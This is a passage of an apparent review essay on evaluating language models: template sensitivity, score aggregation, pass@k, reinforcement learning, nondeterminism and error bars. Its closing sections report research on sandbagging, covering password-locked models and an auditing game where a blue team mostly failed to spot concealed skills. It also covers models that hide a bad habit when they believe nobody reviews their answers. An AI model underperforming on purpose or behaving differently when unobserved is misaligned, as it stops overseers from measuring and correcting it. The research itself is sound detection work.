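The researchers also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. This is fair for ARC-Challenge, where the figure was 86%, but on GPQA Diamond it was 52%, so correctness changed with the template on nearly half of the questions. The total score can still stay steady, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The models always output the most probable token, so random sampling didn't cause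 these changes. But the GPQA answers came from Gemma-2, which has nine billion parameters and probably guesses at many graduate-level questions. A new wording can change whether a guess is right without showing anything about what the model knows.

Of the earlier results, those on formatting are the most open to doubt. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, the method that gave Gemma-2 its range of 65 points. Their spreads were even wider when they checked whether the output began with the expected answer. Marking errors may therefore account for a large part of those spreads. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models, all trained to follow instructions, so their results can't show that the older models were stable. Mizrahi and colleagues accepted only exact matches on BIG-bench, so marking errors may have affected those results too.

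This problem affects DOVE less, because Habba and colleagues took the option closest in meaning to the output as the model's answer. A judge also wouldn't raise the score of a model that always picks the first option, since its answers really are wrong whenever the correct option comes later.

Brittlebench falls in between. Romanou and colleagues asked the models to put the chosen letter inside a special tag, and a program read only the tag's contents. When the prompts had solved examples and added quotation marks, Llama 3.1-8B averaged 11%. Random guessing among four or five options would average 20 to 25%, so many of its outputs probably contained no answer that the program could read. But Hua and colleagues never altered the questions themselves, so their findings don't explain away the harm that typos do.

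A judge also needs a correct answer to compare with, which is missing when the questions ask for a model's opinions.

### Turning ten scores into one

Even with perfect marking, a model tested with ten templates has ten scores, and most readers want one. The scores below are invented, and each is the percentage of correct answers with one template:

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
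|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 84 | 41 | 90 | 62 | 77 | 30 | 81 | 55 | 72 | 48 |
| Model D | 72 | 70 | 76 | 69 | 74 | 71 | 52 | 73 | 68 | 75 |

Each model wins with five of the templates, so an evaluator who picked one template at random would be as likely to favour C as D. The summaries favour different models too:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64 | 70 |
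| Best | 90 | 76 |
| Worst | 30 | 52 |
| Second worst | 41 | 68 |

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing the summary statistic to suit its purpose. A company that builds a product around one fixed template can look for the best one, so it should compare best scores and choose Model C. A developer who wants to know how a model performs across many users' wordings should compare means, which favour Model D. For a product that needs both a high best score and a high mean, they multiply the best score by one minus the gap between the best and the mean. Model C gets 0.90 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.67 and Model D gets 0.76 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.71.

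Such conflicts also occur with real models. Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first on the rhyming task when ranked by best score, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all the paraphrases.

The best score across many templates is partly luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% with each of 175 templates, and an evaluator tests each one on a different random set of 100 questions. The highest score will typically be about 63%, although no template is better than another. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise testing the winning template again on new questions. But a second test wouldn't reveal every misleading score. If OLMo reached 99% only because the correct option always came first, it would do just as well on new questions with the correct option first.

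The worst score is useful to someone who needs to know how badly a model can perform. Cao and colleagues (2024), whom Romanou and colleagues cite, consider it more informative than the average and treat it as a lower bound on capability. But it covers only the wordings somebody tried. If one wording in 50 makes a model fail, ten random wordings have an 18% chance of including at least one of these, and 100 have an 87% chance. Adding wordings can only lower the worst score and raise the best, so two models can be compared on either score only if they were tested on the same wordings.

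Quantiles are less sensitive than the minimum to a single unusual result. The 10th percentile is the score that a model falls below with about a tenth of the wordings. With only ten templates, the second-worst score is a rough substitute. Model D's second-worst score is 68, so its worst score, 52, came from one unusual template. Model C's worst score, 30, was not an isolated result, because it scored only 41 with another template.

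Good estimates of quantiles need many wordings, and each one costs money to run. Sclar and colleagues reduce the cost of finding the best and worst formats by testing in small batches. They spend half their budget on each search. In the search for the best format, they test the formats that have done well so far on more questions. Hua and colleagues describe PromptEval, a method from Polo and colleagues (2024), as estimating the whole distribution of accuracy across prompts.

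A small fraction of the possible runs may be enough. With 100 templates and 1,000 questions, the full table takes 100,000 runs. In a simple version of the idea, an evaluator gives each template 50 questions drawn at random, which takes only 5,000. Some templates will get easier questions by luck, but each question appears under about five templates, so she can estimate its difficulty and correct for it. The correction works if a template helps or hurts equally on all questions, but it would miss a template that causes trouble only with long ones.

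### A score needs a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson argue that none of these numbers supports a claim about capability without a theory of what capability is and how it produces the answers an evaluator sees. Most benchmark reports use the average number of right answers without mentioning that this already assumes such a theory.

The equations for Model A's scores of 72 and 48 had one unknown too many. The missing equation comes from the exam tradition's assumption that the effects of wording cancel out across all natural phrasings.

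If people used Model A's two wordings equally often and no others, then s₁ + s₂ = 0 and θ = 60. If people used the standard wording three times as often as the other, θ would be 66. The model's true level would then depend on how often people use each wording. This is reasonable if capability means average success in use, but strange if capability means something inside the model.

We can't rely on this assumption for ordinary benchmarks, because their makers usually phrase all the questions in the same style. If that style suits a model, it helps on every question, so adding questions doesn't cancel the effect. Jo and Wilson suggest generating many phrasings of each question. They prove that the average score then converges to the true score plus an error, which is the average effect of the generated phrasings. This error shrinks as the generated phrasings come to resemble the natural ones.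 But they say that nobody can know the natural distribution, so nobody can measure the remaining error.

They tried this on seven small open models and eight tasks, with 20 phrasings per question. Scores with the original benchmark wording were up to 15 points above or below the average over the phrasings. On a task about causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but scored below it when averaged over the phrasings. With GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, the gaps were mostly under eight points on a film recommendation task and somewhat larger on GPQA.

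They estimate how uncertain an average is by repeatedly drawing questions at random from the test, each with all its phrasings, and recomputing the average. Keeping the phrasings together matters because 20 versions of one question are much weaker evidence than 20 different questions.

Item response theory gives another meaning to the same answers. In its simplest form, without the wording term, a model with hidden ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

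P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a difference of 1.39 between the model's ability and the questions' difficulty (θ − b). If the questions have difficulty 0, the model's ability is 1.39, but if they have difficulty 2, it is 3.39. Jo and Wilson found, for example, that one Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and on recognising sarcasm, but a lower estimated ability on sarcasm because the word-category questions were harder. The models' rankings were mostly the same under the two theories.

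The results changed more when capability was divided into skills. One theory links each task to a fixed list of skills, and a model needs all the skills a question requires to answer it correctly. Under this theory, poor results on film recommendation could only mean weak social reasoning. Another theory also included world knowledge, which recommending films obviously requires. Under that theory, missing knowledge explained much of the failure, and estimates of social reasoning from the same answers were markedly higher.

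Jo and Wilson consider the objection that a benchmark is only a tool for engineers to check whether their latest change helped. They accept this use, but point out that other people quote the same scores as evidence of progress or safety. They also hold that no theory is strictly better than the others, since each requires different things of the data. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because the two skill theories predict different scores on a new task that needs social reasoning but little knowledge of the world, and an evaluator could run that task to see which prediction holds.

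### Whether an average is a privileged condition

These experiments support the first premise of the argument from variation, that the same queries get different scores in different conditions, but less strongly than the figures from 2023 suggest. With careful marking, rewording the template or paraphrasing a question lowers most newer models' scores only slightly, although individual answers still change and damaged text still lowers scores by several points.

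The third premise, that no condition is privileged over the others, holds fairly well for templates. In Sclar and colleagues' tests, the formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, and we have no reason to treat any one template as the most accurate for every model. But the premise fails for marking, because anyone can read a response and see whether it contains the right answer, just as Austin could take the stick out of the water. The 25% that Gemma-2 scored with one template on ARC-Challenge therefore came from marking its answers wrongly, and we have good reason to prefer the 90%.

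A model's average score over several templates measures how often it succeeds with that particular list of wordings. The average reflects the model's true level only if we assume that the effects of wording cancel out. Averaging also doesn't show which template is the right one, and Model C's mean of 64 isn't its score with any of the ten.

The new question has an answer, but it depends on the list. If an evaluator added five close variants of template 3, and each model scored the same on them as on the original, Model C's mean would rise to 72.7 and Model D's to 72.0, so C would overtake D without any change in either model. The proportion account of fragility had the same problem with its two vases. A company can solve it by sampling prompts its customers write, so that the weights reflect how those customers write. An evaluator who doesn't know the users can publish all ten scores so readers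 can apply their own weights.

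## One prompt, many sampled answers

Even with a single template, random sampling may make a model answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose the true success rate is 2%. One run can't reveal this, so an evaluator samples 1,000 answers. If 21 are right, the rate is probably between 1.4% and 3.2%. The right and wrong answers don't conflict, since one probability explains both.

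It is harder to decide whether a model with a 2% success rate *can* answer the question. Harding and Sharadin are interested in general abilities, such as a batter's ability to hit home runs, rather than the ability to hit one off the next pitch, so a single miss is only weak evidence against the ability. But a batter who hits one home run in 50 swings may have a modest ability or may just be lucky.

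### Pass@k

Evaluators often report the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right, which they call pass@k. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, the chance that 100 answers are all wrong is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so pass@100 is 87%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate pass@k for each question and average the results. A model with an average pass@1 of 2% may have a 2% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case its pass@100 is 87%. Or it may always answer 2% of the questions correctly and never the rest, in which case its pass@100 is still 2%.

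Since nobody knows p, evaluators take n samples, count the c that are right, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose two of ten answers are right and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. Putting 2/10 into the earlier formula gives only 0.49. That shortcut is too low on average because it allows the same wrong answer to appear twice in a group of three. The better formula comes from a 2021 paper on code generation by Mark Chen and colleagues, and most later work uses it.

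### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling could improve weak models' results. They drew 10,000 answers per problem on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, and 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real software bugs.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
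|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% |

The best system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per problem. In many of the experiments, each tenfold increase in attempts added a roughly similar number of solved problems. The pass@k of a single problem rises mostly around k = 1/p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. A steady climb over several orders of magnitude therefore suggests that success rates vary widely across problems, with some taking ten tries and others thousands.

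The larger of two Llama models solved all but one of the school mathematics problems at least once, and the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This often raises accuracy a lot. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trained models can solve problems they couldn't solve before training, or only solve the same problems more often.

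They compared trained models with their base models, that is, the same models before this training, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Both got the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. The next table shows one model with seven billion parameters at several stages of training, tested on 821 olympiad-level problems:

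| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, a base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely, adds no new ones and loses some rare ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions (distillation) had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirms on two smaller models that reinforcement learning raised accuracy without raising pass@k at large k.

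Training raises scores at k = 1 more consistently than it lowers them at large k. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, and three of the trained models matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256. All six beat it on an easier set, where every score was above 96%.

Critics mostly object to counting every right answer as a solution. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models often reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by hand, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of the hardest school problems that the base model solved, and for five of six on AIME 2024. But one of the AIME solutions they print as an example of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The model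 adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. Then it adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so its final answer of 73 is right.

Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier sets, and it had none on a set with many physics problems. The researchers used a small language model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its judgements by hand, but if the model was biased toward tidy, complete solutions, it could still have favoured the trained model.

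Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues object in *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) that large k rewards guessing. On one set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, the base model eventually solved every problem. AIME has a similar weakness, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the 12 AIME problems, out of 30, that the base model could occasionally guess without any working, and the curves looked much the same.

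Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a given proportion of its attempts. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares over all proportions. At k = 256, proportions below 1% get 92% of the weight, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds. On mathematics problems of five kinds that differed from the training problems, the base model got 15% right in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1% right in at least four fifths. After standard reinforcement learning, the figures were 23% and 12%.

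*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that training can lose solutions a model already had because they rarely appear in the training samples. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of perhaps eight solutions to a problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the group average. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the average, and the problem has no direct effect on the model. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups. Training on easier problems also makes the model's outputs less varied, so a rare solution may disappear before the algorithm has reinforced it. Zhou tested this explanation by holding the model close to its original probabilities on any problem where eight samples from the base model were all wrong. In three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k compared with ordinary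 GRPO.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) claim to have added new solutions, not just protected rare ones. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Because the stronger model supplied some of the solutions, reinforcement learning can't account for the whole gain. The half-point loss also suggests that ordinary training usually does a model little harm.

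Part of this dispute is about what to call an ability, which people can disagree about even when they agree on the success rates. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 250 to 1 in 2. The base model already had a 64% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256), so by Yue and colleagues' standard the problem was probably within its reach. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, so by their standard the base model couldn't solve it, unless the test conditions include 256 attempts and a way to find the right one.

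The evidence suggests that, for small open models on mathematics, ordinary training seldom produces solutions that the base model would practically never have sampled. This evidence isn't conclusive even for those models, because a model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of 1%. Wen and colleagues also point out that most studies use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and a much longer training run on a much bigger model could give different results.

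### Why a very large k proves too much

We can't define a model's capability as whatever it gets right in enough attempts. If each attempt has any fixed chance above zero of being correct, pass@k, the probability of at least one correct answer in k attempts, approaches 1 as k grows. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a pass@10 of 94% and a pass@20 of 99.7%.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM, the imaginary model that draws every token at random, would produce any particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. If one correct answer in k samples were enough to show an ability, then for a large enough k UNIFORM could prove theorems, translate Finnish and diagnose diseases. Harding and Sharadin rule this out by requiring a model to succeed reliably.

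The same applies to a real language model, because softmax gives every token some probability. But evaluators often exclude unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the likeliest tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so some answers could never appear. Whether a rare solution is "in" the model then depends partly on a sampling setting. They concede that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would include a correct solution, but reply that their base models succeed within 1,024 attempts. A limit of 1,024 attempts rules out UNIFORM but not someone guessing among four options. The choice of limit also affects the result, since a trained model can be ahead of its base model at k = 16 and behind it at k = 256.

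### Telling a rare ability from luck

An evaluator can first estimate how well guessing would do with the same number of attempts. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, solved 57% of mathematics problems when given 10,000 attempts at each, but no Pythia model solved a single competitive programming problem with as many. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Guessing probably also helps more in mathematics, where many answers are short numbers, than in programming, where a program that passes a set of tests is very hard to produce by chance.

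Guessing doesn't explain all rare successes. Brown and colleagues took school problems that a Llama model got right at most a tenth of the time and read 15 answers that had been marked correct. The reasoning was valid in 11 and invalid in one. The other three were marked correct only because the answer key was wrong.

A rare success is also more useful if someone can identify it. With a proof checker or good software tests, a user can sample until an answer passes, so 56% on SWE-bench Lite means that 56% of the faults get fixed. Without a checker, the user has to choose among the answers. On competition mathematics, the smaller Llama model's pass@k rose from 83% with 100 attempts to 98% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, which is usually wrong when right answers are rare, and also tried having another model score the answers. Over the same range, the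 biggest improvement in the accuracy of the chosen answers was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Checkers also make mistakes, which matter more when correct answers are rarer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also one in 1,000 of the wrong ones. About half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution. In the programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the set listed as correct. A success may also be partly due to the checker, as it can be with a calculator.

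A model with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so successes get more expensive as p falls. In 2024, one attempt at a SWE-bench Lite problem with DeepSeek's model cost $0.0072. At that price, a success costs $0.36 if p is 2% and $7,200 if p is one in a million. No budget would be enough to get UNIFORM's 20-token answer. Rare successes can still be inexpensive if each attempt costs little. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the problems at about $0.12 per solved problem, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% at about $0.64.

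Cost doesn't sharply separate ability from luck, but it helps in choosing k. The company that sorts its customers' letters will run the model once per letter, so it needs pass@1. A safety assessor should set k to the number of attempts that a malicious user could pay for and check.

### Temperature zero does not pick out the best answer

It may seem that all this could be avoided by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model gives one answer per question. But greedy decoding can miss the likeliest whole answer. In the invented example below, a model begins its solution with "First" (probability 0.6) or "Let" (0.4), and can then continue in a few ways:

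| Opening | Probability of the continuation | Probability of the whole solution | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.30 | wrong |
| First | 0.25 | 0.15 | right |
| First | 0.25 | 0.15 | right |
| Let | 0.90 | 0.36 | right |
| Let | 0.10 | 0.04 | wrong |

Greedy decoding chooses "First" and then the most likely continuation, so it gets the question wrong every time. The most likely whole solution begins with "Let" and is right, and sampling at temperature 1 gives a right answer 66% of the time. With different probabilities, the greedy answer could be right and most of the samples wrong. Even the most likely whole solution isn't always the best, since it may be a common mistake.

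No other temperature has special status either. Yue and colleagues found that their base model got worse above temperature 1, while the trained model stayed fairly stable, so the choice of temperature can affect which model looks better. At temperature zero, every attempt would be the same, so more attempts wouldn't help either model.

Even greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, can give different answers to the same prompt. The function from tokens to scores is deterministic, but computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. When two tokens have almost the same score, a change in the order of addition can change which one comes first, and the rest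 of the answer may then be different. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which greedy decoding picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another.

The order of the additions can depend on how many other people are using the service. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split the arithmetic differently for batches of different sizes. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this in 2025 as a main reason most commercial models give varying answers at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding in 12 set-ups with different chips, numbers of chips and batch sizes. Accuracy varied substantially between set-ups when the calculations used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but hardly at all when they used a more precise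 32-bit format.

Engineers can remove this variation. Some systems now produce identical outputs regardless of the batch, which helps anyone who needs to repeat a test exactly. But *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out that repeatability does not make a model correct.

### How far a score can move by chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to report how precise their scores are. The usual measure is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If a model answers n independent questions once each and gets a share p of them right, it is

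SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that gets 80% of 500 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%, so another model that scores 82% is not clearly better. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a more precise result, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

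The standard error combines the luck of the draw with the luck of which questions are on the test. More samples per question reduce only the first. Suppose each accounts for half of the variance of 0.16 in the example. With ten answers per question, the standard error is

√((0.08 + 0.08/10)/500) = 0.013

or 1.3 points. However many answers the evaluator samples, it won't fall below 1.26 unless she adds questions. If she mistakenly treated the 5,000 answers as 5,000 separate questions, she would report 0.6 points, less than half the correct figure. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones people usually report. It also includes a new analysis of a public ranking of models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant.

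If the test had 500 questions, the invented Model A's scores of 72 and 48 would each have a standard error of about two points, so the 24-point gap between the two templates is too large to be due to chance.

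## Models that do worse on a test than they can

A model may have a skill and still do badly with every prompt an evaluator tries. If the model underperforms deliberately, researchers call this sandbagging. Sandbagging is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows what they would have scored without it, so researchers have built models that they know have a hidden skill.

### Password-locked models

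Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained strong models to give good answers when the input contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Anyone who doesn't know the password sees only the weaker model's performance. The strong models had seven billion parameters, and most of the weak ones had one billion. The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects.

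Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across typical inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary isn't. This condition also excludes the prompt containing the correct sum, the example that led Harding and Sharadin to reject the practitioners' view of ability. The usual password only said that the problem was special and should be read carefully, so it can't have supplied the skill. On this definition, a model can score badly with every ordinary prompt and still possess a high capability.

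The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. On tasks with long answers, repeated training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of a correct option conveys less than a whole solution and is easier to memorise. Training on one kind of mathematics problem also recovered hidden performance on the others, even when each kind had its own password.

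Fine-tuning worked less well when the example solutions came from a mediocre model, Llama-7B. The locked models overtook that model but often stayed far below the level they reached with the password, however many solutions they trained on. Reinforcement learning, which needs no example solutions, recovered most of the hidden skill in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there were too few correct solutions to reinforce. Zhou described the same obstacle for groups of eight wrong answers.

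Skills hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. Most of the strong models had extra training on the task before they were locked, so good answers were probably easy to elicit. In a toy experiment with much smaller networks, those that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that learned it afterwards.

### An auditing game

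Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people who didn't know could find out. One team, the red team, prepared five models, some of which underperformed on at least one task unless the input contained a password. It also gave some models odd habits to distract the other side. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers, first without training the models and later with permission to fine-tune them. The table shows how likely it thought each model was to be sandbagging:

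| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagger on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest small model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, after up to 160 hours of work, the blue team was right only about Oak. It reported that Cedar was the only model fit for release. In the second phase it was right about Cedar and Maple, which was still worse than the average result of tossing a coin for each model. Under the rules, a sandbagger counted as caught only if the team was at least 90% confident, which probably made the team's confidence figures more extreme.

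The blue team relied heavily on prompts in the first phase. It tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagger's score to jump when the right prompt overcame its concealment. But irrelevant prompts also raised the scores of honest models, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a network of that size to do better, so it mistook Yew's lack of ability for concealment. An automated transcript reader also flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half.

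The team also had deception probes, simple classifiers that check a network's internal activations for signs of dishonesty. On many tasks, the probes correctly gave higher readings for Cedar than for the honest reference model. But double negatives also raised the readings, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to change its mind about Cedar.

Fine-tuning on one correct solution worked much better. It raised Cedar's performance above the level Cedar reached with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but in a check after the game, it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

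The study is too small to show how often such audits would fail, since it had one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice game. In the practice game, where the red team put in less effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the honest models. The red team also directly trained the sandbaggers to underperform. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes this developer-induced sandbagging from model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from a model's own learned objectives. The study shows that concealment can be hard to detect, but gives no evidence that any ordinary model conceals anything.

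Some sandbaggers might be detectable because they score below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from psychologists' tests for faked memory problems. Someone who guesses at 100 four-option questions will get ten or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tests. A score that low therefore suggests that the person knows the right answers and avoids them. But the small language models in the study, when told to underperform, favoured certain answer positions instead, which leaves the score near chance if the correct options are evenly spread. A model like Cedar, which imitated a weaker model, needn't score below chance either. A very low score can also have a cause other than sandbagging, such as the order of the options, which probably explained OLMo's 1%.

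### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Oak's password raised its score on the hacking tasks by only 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 35. If the password stopped all of Oak's concealment, concealment can't account for the other 22 points. Fine-tuning may have taught Oak something, or it may have brought out an ability that Oak wasn't using even with the password. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the method keeps whichever stage of training scores highest on the evaluation.

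The obvious explanation for the results at noughts and crosses, another task in the game, is that training taught the models which moves to make. Training on a single winning or drawn match took most models close to 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves from that match.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more likely to produce behaviour it could already reach from training that extends what it can reach. The training method alone doesn't determine which of these happens. Good demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely, as Yue and colleagues concluded for mathematics.

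If a model needs only a few examples to do a task well, that suggests it already had the skill. One worked program can't teach programming in general, so if it makes a model much better at hundreds of different programming problems, the model probably had most of the skill already. Greenblatt and colleagues even found that training on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy on two of four tasks. Those answers can hardly have taught the model to do better than the weak model.

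Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its examples. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits, so a correct answer to which it gave 50% costs one bit. The excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average cost per answer on new questions.

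Suppose two models can only guess at some yes-or-no questions. Both train on 100 examples and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits per new question, or about 93% probability on the correct answer. The first model's loss is one bit on each of the first two examples and 0.1 bits on each of the other 98, a total of 11.8 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits. The second model's loss is one bit on each of the first 60 examples and 0.1 bits on each of the other 40, so its EDL is 64 − 10 = 54 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the second gained 30 times as much information from the examples. It was probably learning the skill, whereas the first may only have needed to find out what the questions meant.

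No particular number of bits separates training that reveals an ability from training that teaches one, because a simple rule takes few bits to teach and the number measured also depends on the training algorithm. Some of what the model learns may be only the form of the answer, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the bits for the answer itself and not for the words around it.

An evaluator can also train the model on one task and test it on another. In the auditing game, training Cedar on one solution to a science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking tasks and by 41 at noughts and crosses. That solution can't have taught Cedar how to break into a computer. But training on a single programming solution also raised the score of an honest model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, as much as training on those tasks did. So when a model improves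 on a task unrelated to its training, this suggests that it already had the ability, but doesn't show that anything was concealing it. If the model doesn't improve, it may still have the ability. Oak underperformed on only one set of tasks, and training it on other tasks didn't improve its score on that set.

Changes that carry no information about the task would be even better evidence. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to their models' parameters, which can't teach a model chemistry but might disrupt whatever makes it underperform. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, its best score with noise was on average 9% higher than without, compared with 4% on other tasks. This difference was too small and unreliable to identify sandbaggers, and both gains were probably partly luck, because the researchers took the best result from several noise levels. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability*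 reports that switching off certain attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) recovers suppressed performance and largely preserves accuracy in honest use. If removing part of a network improves its answers, the rest of the network must already have been able to produce them.

The third approach is to give the same training to a model that never had the skill. If it improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill to both. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for behaviour rather than skill. They built five pairs of models. In each pair, only one model had a bad habit, such as leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, and it showed the habit only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack brought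 out the habit at indistinguishable rates in both models. The researchers then trained both on examples of the habit but let only 5% of the parameters change. The model with the hidden habit picked it up faster in all five pairs.

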